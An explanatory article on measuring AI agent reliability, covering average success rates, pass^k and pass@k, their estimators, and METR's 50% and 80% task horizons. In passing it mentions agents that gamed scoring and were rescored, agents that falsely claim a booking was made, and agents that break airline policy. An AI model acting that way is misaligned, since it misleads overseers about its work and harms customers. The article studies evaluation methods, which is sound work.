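# Consistency and high-reliability task horizons compared with average success in AI agents

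## What agent success rates measure and what they leave out

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, which are functions that let it search a database, run code or issue a refund. Developers and researchers usually measure an agent by its average success rate, the share of its attempts at a set of test tasks that succeed. But an agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail the identical task on the next, and the average does not show whether its failures come from tasks it cannot do or from bad luck on tasks it can. Since 2024 researchers have therefore also used stricter measures, such as the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts and the length of task it can finish four times in five. Whether these measures improve as fast as the average matters most to people who want an agent to act without anyone checking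 its work.

### How a test of an agent works

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to move her flight to the following day. The agent asks for her user ID and reservation number, uses tools to look up the booking and search for flights, and then has to apply the airline's policy. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer-service tests, includes such a policy. An agent may not change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but it may change them on other tickets if the origin, destination and type of trip stay the same. Before it changes anything, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. The tool that updates reservations does not check the fare rules, so an agent can change a basic economy ticket and leave the customer happy, but still fail because it broke the policy.

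The language model runs inside a scaffold, which is software that passes it the customer's messages, carries out the tool calls it writes and returns the results until the conversation ends. A test score measures the model and the scaffold together, and changing the scaffold can change the score a great deal. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral 2 in two scaffolds on the same 500 programming tasks. It solved 63.5% of them in one and 34.9% in the other.

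A task consists of the customer's request, the initial state of the database, the tools, and a rule for deciding what counts as success. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks scored the same way. A trial is one complete, independent attempt at a task, and every trial of a task starts from the same initial state, including the same customer, booking, and seats on sale. In the airline tests, a second language model, called the simulated user, plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see, so the wording of the conversation varies between trials but the request stays the same.

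When the conversation ends, an automatic grader decides whether the trial succeeded. In the airline tests, the grader is a program that compares the final database with the one correct final database and checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as a price. The agent must get both right, and there is no partial credit. Only one final database is correct because the task writers specify the customer's wishes in enough detail that the policy allows only one outcome. The agent may still ask its questions in any order and look up whatever it likes. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that the grader checks the database instead of the conversation because an agent can say "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists. Thinkingbox, the benchmark of 507 business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), also compares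 databases, and an agent passes only if it makes exactly the required changes.

Graders sometimes pass runs that should fail and fail runs that should pass. An agent that moves the flight correctly but never asks the customer to confirm has broken the policy, yet a grader that checks only the database will pass it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy on a flight-booking task from the successor to the airline tests. The loophole served the customer better than the official answer, but the grader marked it as a failure. Plain errors in the answer key are more common than cases like this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found faults in the remaining 24. A wrong answer key can make a good agent fail a task every time, so when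 a score sheet shows that an agent never completes a task, the key may be at fault.

### How the average is computed

Each task has a per-task success rate for a given agent: the probability that the agent succeeds on that task in a single trial. Nobody can observe this probability directly. Researchers estimate it by running the task n times, counting the c trials that succeed, and dividing c by n. The average success rate is the mean of these fractions over all T tasks in the benchmark:

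average success rate = (c₁/n + c₂/n + … + c_T/n) / T

Papers also write it as pass@1 or pass^1, and many simply call it accuracy.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example of an agent that faces two tasks. The first comes up 75% of the time, and the agent completes it in 20% of attempts. The second comes up 25% of the time, and the agent completes it in 80% of attempts. The agent's average success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which is not its success rate on either task. If the two tasks swapped frequencies, the same agent would average 65% with no change in what it can do. An average success rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as the agent, and it applies to an airline's real customers, for example, only to the extent that their requests resemble that mix.

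Most studies of agents report the fraction of tasks that succeeded when each was run once, as Bjarnason and colleagues point out. To measure how much results vary between runs, they ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems graded by running the software's own tests. Across these 60,000 trials, the gap between the best and worst runs of the same agent was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The variation remained even with the model's temperature at zero, which should in theory remove the randomness from its choice of words. A gain of two or three points based on one run of each agent may therefore be due entirely to chance.

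Running enough trials can make the average success rate on a fixed benchmark as precise as needed, but the average still doesn't show how successes and failures are distributed across the tasks.

### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can both average 60% on a benchmark of ten tasks but differ in consistency. The steady agent completes the same six tasks on every run and always fails the other four, while the erratic agent has a 60% chance of completing any given task.

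| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each of tasks 1 to 6 | 100% | 60% |
| Success rate on each of tasks 7 to 10 | 0% | 60% |
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that two runs agree on all ten tasks | 100% | about 1 in 700 |

A single run may well not distinguish the steady agent from the erratic one, since the erratic agent also scores exactly six out of ten in about a quarter of its runs. A second run nearly always does, because the steady agent fails the same four tasks again while the erratic agent almost certainly fails a different set. Repeated trials therefore reveal the difference if evaluators keep the results for each task, but averaging those results hides it.

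Real agents lie somewhere between these extremes, as a rough calculation for Devstral 2 shows. If each of the 500 programming tasks had carried the same 63.5% chance of success, the scores of whole runs would have had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If the agent had always solved some tasks and always failed the rest, the scores would not have varied at all. The actual standard deviation was 1.1 points, though ten runs give only a rough estimate. Agents also differ in how much their results vary. On a set of 85 scientific programming tasks in *ScienceIDE* (2026), an agent built on Google's Gemini had both successes and failures on 33 tasks when it repeated them, compared with eight tasks for an agent built on the model Astra. These counts alone do not show that one agent is more consistent than another at the same average, because an agent that almost always or almost never succeeds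 has little room to vary.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the steady agent is far easier for the airline to manage. Engineers can study the four tasks it fails, and the airline can send those requests to its staff until the failures are fixed. The erratic agent has no fixed set of failing tasks to study or reassign. Their example is a refund agent that approves a request on three attempts out of five and refuses the identical request on the other two. Two customers in the same position then get different answers, and the company faces reputational and possibly legal problems.

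For a customer who makes a single request picked at random from the ten, the two agents are equally good, since each gives her a 60% chance of success. The steady agent's advantage also depends on recognizing the requests it can't handle before it acts on them. This is harder with customers' requests than with benchmark tasks, which are numbered and can be matched to past results.

The erratic agent is better for some uses, such as when a programmer can check each result immediately and discard the bad ones. In five attempts, it has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once on any task, while the steady agent will fail its four tasks however often it tries. A failed attempt does less harm here than in the airline's case, because the programmer can delete a bad patch, but a customer whose flight the agent has wrongly cancelled may not get her seat back.

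### Why this became a question

Average success rates on agent benchmarks rose quickly from 2024. According to Anthropic, language models went from 40% to more than 80% on SWE-bench Verified in one year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that the best score on OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks across several operating systems, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. These figures alone would have led a reader to expect fewer complaints about unreliable AI.

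Anthropic interviewed 80,508 Claude users in December 2025 and reports in *What 81,000 people want from AI* that unreliability was the most common worry, raised by 26.7% of them. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which draws on a survey of more than 49,000 software developers, reports that more of them were using AI tools than before but that their trust in the results had fallen.

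In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the developers of 86 agents in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Reliability was the developers' biggest difficulty, and they mostly dealt with it by keeping people closely involved. Sixty-eight percent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% of the teams relied mainly on human judgment to evaluate the results.

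None of this shows that agents fail erratically. A user who calls a tool unreliable may only mean that it is often wrong, which is a complaint about the average. Many of the people Anthropic interviewed were thinking of invented citations and the work of checking answers, and they were talking more about AI in general than about agents. Still, their complaints were a reason to ask whether the average was the right measure, and by then researchers had begun to build others. In 2024 Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that all of k trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time or, in the stricter version, 80% of the time.

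Researchers can use these measures to test the complaint by checking whether pass^k and the 80% time horizon improved more slowly than average success from the models of 2024 to those of late 2026. It is quite possible that they did not, because an agent that gets better at everything should also fail less often on its second and third attempts. In that case, the users' distrust would need another explanation.

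Any such gap can matter more in unsupervised deployment, where an agent's actions take effect before a person has reviewed them. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a coding assistant, whose suggestions a programmer reads before accepting, with an airline's customer-service agent, whose refunds are final once issued. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as the coding assistant but unacceptable as the customer-service agent. How much repeatable success the customer-service agent needs depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone would notice it in time.

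## pass^k: the chance of succeeding every time

A customer-service agent usually gets only one chance with each customer, and it has to handle a request the same way for the thousandth customer as for the first. With this in mind, Yao and colleagues at the AI company Sierra published τ-bench in 2024 together with a metric called pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"). It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k trials of a task.

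### The tests and their first result

τ-bench has 50 tasks set at an airline and 115 at an online shop. The shop's agent works under a written policy and has fifteen tools, seven of which can change a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In one task the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't have both. Her script tells her to choose whichever saves her more money and to ask about both amounts. The trial succeeds only if the agent returns the bottle, makes no other change to the database, and tells her both figures, $54.04 and $41.64.

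Yao and colleagues wanted each task to have only one correct outcome, so they drafted a script, had an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo attempt the task, read the conversation and rewrote anything ambiguous. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with that agent and checked the tasks it rarely or never completed. They concede that tuning the scripts with one model may have introduced some bias.

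The best of the twelve models tested was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which averaged 61.2% on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail was under 25%, meaning it had less than a one in four chance of getting a randomly chosen retail task right in all eight runs. GPT-4o is an old model now, but its two retail scores still illustrate well how the measure works.

### pass^k and its opposite, pass@k

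Suppose an agent's success rates on T tasks are p₁, p₂, …, p_T. If the trials are independent, the chance that it completes the first task k times out of k is p₁ multiplied by itself k times, or p₁^k. Averaging over the tasks gives

pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p_T^k) / T

Researchers who test models on writing code had long used the opposite measure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. The chance that all k trials of the first task fail is (1 − p₁)^k, so

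pass@k = 1 − ((1 − p₁)^k + (1 − p₂)^k + … + (1 − p_T)^k) / T

At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the average success rate. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises. The two measures stay equal for the steady agent from the earlier example, which always completes the same six tasks out of ten, but they diverge for the erratic agent, which has a 60% chance on each task.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
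|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent, pass^k | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Steady agent, pass@k | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic agent, pass^k | 60% | 36% | 13% | 1.7% |
| Erratic agent, pass@k | 60% | 84% | 97% | 99.9% |

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026) calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving". A twenty-sided die that passes only when it lands on one particular face fails 95% of the time, but its pass@100, the chance of passing at least once in 100 rolls, is 99.4%. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, would keep pass@k for simple tasks with a reliable automatic check and no person waiting for the answer. But pass^k is just as extreme in the other direction. An agent that completes a task 95% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of completing it 100 times in a row, and a large enough k brings any imperfect agent's score close to zero.

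Used together, pass@k and pass^k can show what kind of improvement a developer has made. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen3.8-27B on the five business settings of the Thinkingbox benchmark before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which is extra training that rewards successful attempts. Average success rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the setting. Pass@20 barely changed, while pass^5 and pass^20 rose. The training had mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already do, and had added few new ones.

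### Estimating pass^k from a few trials

Like the average, pass^k has to be estimated from n trials of each task, of which c succeed. Yao and colleagues use these formulas for a single task and then average over tasks:

estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the first formula gives the share of possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. Suppose an agent completes a task in six of eight trials and k is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four trials, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because only two trials failed and any group of four includes at least one success.

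Many people instead use the shortcut of raising the observed success rate to the power k. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a short guide for developers, gives (c/n)^k as the formula for pass^k. In the example above, this yields 0.75^4, or 0.32, about 50% higher than the other estimate.

The shortcut is too high on average because, as Milletarì and Kundu explain, it amounts to drawing k trials with replacement, so one success can count several times. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, so its true pass^2 is 25%, and an evaluator runs two trials. Both trials succeed a quarter of the time, and both formulas then give 1. Both trials fail a quarter of the time, and both formulas then give 0. In the remaining half of cases, one trial succeeds, and the shortcut gives 0.25 while the group-counting formula gives 0. Over many repetitions, the shortcut averages 37.5%, while the group-counting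 formula averages the true value of 25%.

With many trials, the shortcut and the unbiased formula give nearly the same result. For an agent that succeeds 70 times in 100, the example in the developers' guide, the shortcut gives a pass^3 of 34.3% and the unbiased formula gives 33.9%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that the same kind of shortcut underestimates pass@k. Using both shortcuts therefore tends to make an agent look more consistent than it is.

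An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong for any one task. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents on simulated users, describes an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials and calculates its pass^8 as 2.2%. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, its true pass^8 is 17%. Ten trials would give an estimate of 100% about 11% of the time, 20% about 27% of the time, and 2.2% or zero the rest of the time. These estimates average 17%, but only the 20% is close to it, so the estimate for a single task would be far off nearly three times in four. The formula is useful because benchmarks average its estimates over many tasks, where the errors largely cancel.

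### Why the overall average won't do

Raising the benchmark average to the power k, instead of using per-task results, can underestimate pass^k. For GPT-4o on the retail tasks, it gives 0.61^8, or about 2%, but the measured figure was roughly twelve times as high.

Pass^k raises the agent's success rate on each task to the power k and then averages the results, which is not the same as raising its average success rate to the power k. The two are equal only when the agent has the same success rate on every task, like the erratic agent. When the rates differ, pass^k is higher, because raising k barely reduces the contribution of tasks that the agent nearly always completes. The steady agent is at the other extreme, with a pass^k equal to its average success rate for every k. An agent that averages 61% must therefore have a pass^8 between 2% and 61%. GPT-4o's pass^8 of nearly 25% means that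 its failures were concentrated in some tasks, but also that it completed plenty of tasks on some trials and failed them on others.

Results on other benchmarks are similar. On the hardest level of *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, a GPT-4o agent averaged 22.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated pass^5 from ten runs per task on SWE-bench Verified for Devstral 2 and DeepSWE-preview, a smaller model trained specifically for coding.

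| Agent and tasks | Average success | k | Average to the power k | Measured pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail | 61.2% | 8 | 2% | under 25% |
| GPT-4o, CORE-Bench hard level | 22.2% | 3 | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 5 | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral 2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 5 | 10% | 49.1% |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses this gap as a diagnostic. If measured pass^k is far above the average success rate raised to the power k, trials of the same task share something, such as the task's difficulty or a prompt, and evaluators shouldn't treat all trials as independent draws with the same success rate.

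On a real benchmark, pass^k levels off at the share of tasks the agent never fails, which may be large. Explanations of pass^k often omit this. In its guide, Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so has a 42% chance of passing all three trials, which is right for one task, but then says that pass^k falls to 0% by k = 10.

The average success rate to the power k is the chance that an agent correctly handles k requests picked at random from the benchmark. For eight customers with such requests, that chance is 0.6^8, or 1.7%, for both the steady and the erratic agent. *AgentWorld* describes pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but that is true only if all eight want the same thing. An airline should therefore use the average success rate to estimate its chance of getting through a day without an error, and pass^k to find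 out whether customers with identical requests will get identical treatment.

### What the score includes besides the agent

Yao and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the agent's model and to one for the simulated customer, so much of the variation between trials comes from how the customer talks. They intended this, because a good agent should handle the same request however the customer phrases it, and pass^k on τ-bench measures whether it does.

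Some of the customer's behavior is plain error, however. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed GPT-4o conversations on the retail tasks and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's script, which they then fixed. They also tried four ways of simulating the airline customer, such as having the model check its replies before sending them. The same GPT-4o agent scored from 30.0% to 40.6% depending on the method, although with three trials on each of 50 tasks, some of that spread may be chance. For each method, they read 50 failed conversations and blamed the simulated user for one or two.

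Pass^k magnifies even an error rate this small. One or two failures in 50 works out to between 1.3% and 2.4% of all conversations, including successful ones. If a simulated user spoiled that many conversations at random, an agent that never made a mistake would have a pass^8 of only 82% to 90%. The counts are too small to use for correcting scores, but they suggest that a pass^8 of 100% may be out of reach on a benchmark of this kind.

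Ambiguous tasks have a similar effect. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. An agent that saves the script there half the time gets a 50% success rate and a pass^8 of 0.4%. The ambiguity therefore lowers its average score by half a task and its pass^8 score by almost a whole task. A wrong answer key that makes the agent fail every time lowers both scores by the same amount.

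When graders award points instead of a pass or fail, pass^k also requires a threshold for success. *Claw-Eval* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.75 and counts a task toward pass^3 only if all three trials reach it. Moving the threshold to 0.70 or 0.80 barely changed the ranking of models. At 0.90 the ranking changed more, and its Kendall correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.74 (1 means the rankings are identical).

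*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the estimators assume earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones. If the agent cancels a booking in the first trial and the evaluator doesn't restore it, the second trial is a different task. The Thinkingbox software in *One Success Isn't Reliability* therefore resets the database and opens a separate tool session for every attempt.

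### Choosing k and the number of trials

No value of k is standard. *Claw-Eval* uses 3, *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses 20, and Yao and colleagues plotted their retail results up to 32. The choice matters because an agent with a 90% chance of completing each task has a pass^3 of 73%, a pass^8 of 43% and a pass^20 of 12%. Pass^k scores are comparable only at the same k and on the same tasks.

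Evaluators need at least k trials of each task to estimate pass^k. With exactly k trials, the estimate is the share of tasks the agent solved every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures reliability this way, sorting tasks into those an agent solved on every run, on some runs and on none. Extra trials make the estimate less variable because they supply many more groups of k trials. For a task with an 80% success rate, Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula gives the pass^4 estimate a standard error of 0.49 with four trials and 0.31 with eight.

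A perfect record over a few trials is weak evidence about any one task. An agent with a 90% success rate has a 43% chance of succeeding in eight trials out of eight, and that record is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%. Rankings by pass@k are also often unstable when there are few trials, so *Don't Pass@k*, by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, proposes Bayesian estimates instead, which give a range of plausible success rates for a model.

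Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that evaluators comparing two agents' average success on the same 500 coding tasks need about nine runs of each agent to detect a difference of two percentage points, and 36 to detect a difference of one. This allows for a 20% chance of missing a real difference. Two runs of each are enough to detect a difference of five points.

More trials per task can't make up for having too few tasks. *APEX-Agents* (2026) reports pass^8 from eight trials on each of 480 professional tasks, so each task counts as a single yes or no. If the tasks are a random sample of the work in question, a pass^8 of 25% has a standard error of about two percentage points with 480 tasks, four with the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, and six with its 50 airline tasks.

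Evaluators can easily underestimate the uncertainty in an average success rate by treating every trial as independent evidence. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each and found that the average had a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 trials as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, which kept shrinking as they added trials even though the number of tasks stayed at 20.

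## Task horizons at 50% and 80% success

Once agents complete nearly every task in a benchmark, average success rate and pass^k no longer distinguish them well. METR wanted a scale that covers both very weak and very strong models, so it based its 50% and 80% time horizons on the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method.

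### From timed people to a curve

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, with the goal of making it thirty times faster, takes about eight hours. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

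METR assigns each task a time based on how long humans take to complete it. For all but the shortest tasks, it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two times is the square root of their product. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. David Rein, a METR researcher, said on episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that METR uses the geometric mean because some people take much longer than others, and it doesn't want the slowest to dominate the result.

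Kwa and colleagues left out failed human attempts when estimating how long tasks take, because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom, and because the pay scheme encouraged them to give up early. But when half the people who try a task fail, the successful times alone probably understate its difficulty. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons became 28% to 47% longer, but their doubling time changed by less than 10%.

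The human times are also noisy. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When METR has no time from a successful human attempt, it uses an estimate, as it does for 26 of the 31 longest tasks.

The agent then attempts every task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports six independent runs per task, compared with about eight in the 2025 paper. Each run counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, the agent must reach a threshold based on human performance to succeed. Reviewers also check for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring and rescore them where necessary.

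Finally, METR fits a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task. Each task in a large group of similar tasks gets less weight, so that no single kind of task dominates the fit.

### The formula and its slope

METR uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. The predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

success(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h50 − log₂ t)))

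Here h50 is the agent's 50% horizon and b is the slope of its curve. When t equals h50, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives one half. Each time the task length halves, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are multiplied by e^b. The larger b is, the narrower the range of task lengths over which the agent goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing.

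At the 80% horizon the odds of success are 4 to 1, so b × (log₂ h50 − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Solving for t gives

h80 = h50 × 2^(−1.386/b)

The horizon ratio, which is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon, is therefore

h50 / h80 = 2^(1.386/b)

This ratio depends only on the slope. The 50% horizon is 2.6 times the 80% horizon at a slope of 1 and 6.8 times at a slope of 0.5, whether the 50% horizon is ten minutes or ten hours. If a new model has twice the 50% horizon of its predecessor and the same slope, its 80% horizon is also twice as long. The 80% horizon can grow more slowly than the 50% horizon only if the slope falls from one model to the next.

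METR derives both horizons from one fitted curve for each agent, so results on tasks of every length affect both h50 and b. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, warns in a later note for METR that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at very long tasks. The new successes flatten the curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks even if the agent does those as well as before. The slopes are also hard to estimate. METR's curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better when all models shared one slope than when each had its own. With a shared slope, the ratio between the two horizons would be the same for every model.

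### GPT-5 as an example

In August 2025 METR published a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. The horizon ratio is 5.5, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.56. Each halving of task length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.8. Its predicted success rate rises from 50% on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes to 64% on tasks half as long and 76% on tasks a quarter as long.

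The same formula gives a task length for any other success rate:

| Predicted success rate | Task length for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 99% | about half a minute |

All of these lengths are rough. The confidence interval for GPT-5's 50% horizon ran from 68 to 281 minutes, and the estimate rose to 214 minutes when METR retested the model on the enlarged suite.

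### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

The half-minute figure for GPT-5 is an extrapolation, and the original suite had few tasks near that length to check it against. The shortest tasks in the suite, which Kwa and colleagues assembled, mostly take people 2 to 15 seconds, and most of the others take more than four minutes. An estimate between the two groups depends heavily on the assumption that success follows a logistic curve.

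METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks. These tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and makes it harder to measure reliably how long humans take. The result would also be more sensitive to choices in the analysis and to broken tasks.

In a note for METR, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than METR's entire suite contains. Even then, an agent with a 99% success rate would fail only about three of the 300. If the tasks were too alike, they might not include the kind that the agent fails in real use. Scoring errors would also have to affect far fewer than 1% of tasks. If such errors made 2% of the tasks impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

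METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar. The pace would be the same if each agent's success followed a logistic curve with the same slope. But METR also finds that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. If models failed 2% of even the shortest tasks, they would have no 99% horizon, even if their 50% horizons kept doubling.

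### How an 80% horizon differs from pass^k

An 80% horizon of 25 minutes means that the agent's predicted success rate, averaged over different tasks of about that length, is 80%. It does not mean that the agent completes each of those tasks four times in five. METR would predict the same success rate for an agent that always completes four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest as for one with an 80% chance on each, although the first agent's pass^8 would be far higher.

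GPT-5's actual results fell between these extremes. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its true success rate was 100% on the first group, 0% on the second, and 50% on each task in the third, its average success rate would be 50% and its pass^8 about 33%. If it had a 50% chance on every task, the average would be the same, but pass^8 would be only 0.4%.

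The 33% figure is probably somewhat too high, because with so few runs per task, GPT-5 may have appeared to master some tasks that it would occasionally fail.

The 80% horizon is stricter than the 50% horizon because it refers to easier tasks, on which the agent succeeds more often. It does not require the agent to succeed repeatedly at the same task. So an agent could lengthen its 80% horizon by learning to do tasks it had always failed, without becoming more consistent on tasks where its results vary.

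An agent can have a large horizon ratio without being erratic. Suppose an agent gets the same result every time it attempts a given task. If the time humans take were a poor guide to which tasks are hard for it, the agent would fail some short tasks and complete some long ones, and METR would fit a shallow curve with a large horizon ratio. Human time is an imperfect guide in practice. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 features that make work "messier", such as a limited resource or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points.

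### Running time and delegation

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, although people sometimes take it to mean that an agent can work on its own for two hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent can also run for far longer than its horizon. If it spent days solving a thousand one-hour math problems, METR would count that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work splits easily into independent pieces.

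An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% success may still be too unreliable for some jobs that take less than two hours. METR predicts that it will fail half of two-hour tasks, and one in five tasks even at its 80% horizon. Kwa points out in his note for METR that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

These predictions apply to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have clear goals, and in which a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. The agents don't have to coordinate with anyone, and their environment seldom changes except through their own actions. Horizons also vary by type of work, and Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

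The human times in METR's tests also come from people new to the project, so a company can't simply substitute its own staff's times. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the regular maintainers of some of METR's software and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. Agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted it about 30 times and never succeeded. All three models had 50% horizons longer than five minutes, so a manager who went by the maintainer's time would have expected them to succeed more often than not.

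## What it means for reliability to lag behind average success

The claim that reliability lags behind average success can mean three things, and the same scores can support one while contradicting another. Suppose an airline tests each year's best agent on the same tasks. Between last year and this year, average success rose from 60% to 80% and pass^8 rose from 20% to 45%.

A level gap is the difference between an agent's average success and its pass^8 at one moment, which is 35 points for this year's agent. A calendar lag is the time between the average reaching a value and the stricter measure reaching it. The average reached 60% last year, and pass^8 still hasn't. A trend gap is a difference in how fast the two measures improve from one model generation to the next. Here pass^8 gained 25 points and the average gained 20, so reliability is behind but catching up in points.

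One agent's scores can establish a level gap. Establishing a trend gap requires scores from at least two generations of agents on the same tasks and at the same k, and a choice of how to measure improvement. Establishing a calendar lag requires dated scores that continue until the stricter measure reaches a value the average reached earlier. Rabanser and colleagues assert a trend gap, writing that reliability gains lag behind accuracy improvements. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, describes a calendar lag. He estimates that agents will take 14 months to go from 50% to 80% success on the same tasks.

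### Why there is always a level gap

Pass^8 can never exceed average success, because an agent that succeeds in all eight trials of a task has also succeeded in the first. Similarly, the 80% horizon cannot exceed the 50% horizon, because an agent's predicted success falls as tasks get longer. A report that an agent's pass^8 is below its average is therefore informative only if it gives the size of the gap or how the gap has changed.

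The size can mislead too, because it changes with the average even when nothing else does. If all tasks are equally hard for an agent, its pass^8 is its average to the power 8:

| Average success | pass^8 | Gap in points | Points pass^8 gains per extra point of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 49.6 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 58.3 | 0.2 |
| 74% | 9.0% | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 43.0% | 47.0 | 3.8 |
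| 95% | 66.3% | 28.7 | 5.6 |
| 99% | 92.3% | 6.7 | 7.5 |

This agent is always equally likely to succeed on every task, but the gap between its average success and pass^8 still changes as it improves. The gap widens by 15 points as the average rises from 50% to 74%, then shrinks because pass^8 must now rise faster in points than the average. An observer might wrongly conclude that developers neglected reliability at first and later started to fix it. The turning point depends on k. The gap peaks at an average of 58% for pass^3 and 85% for pass^20, so two benchmarks that use different values of k could show opposite trends for the same series of models.

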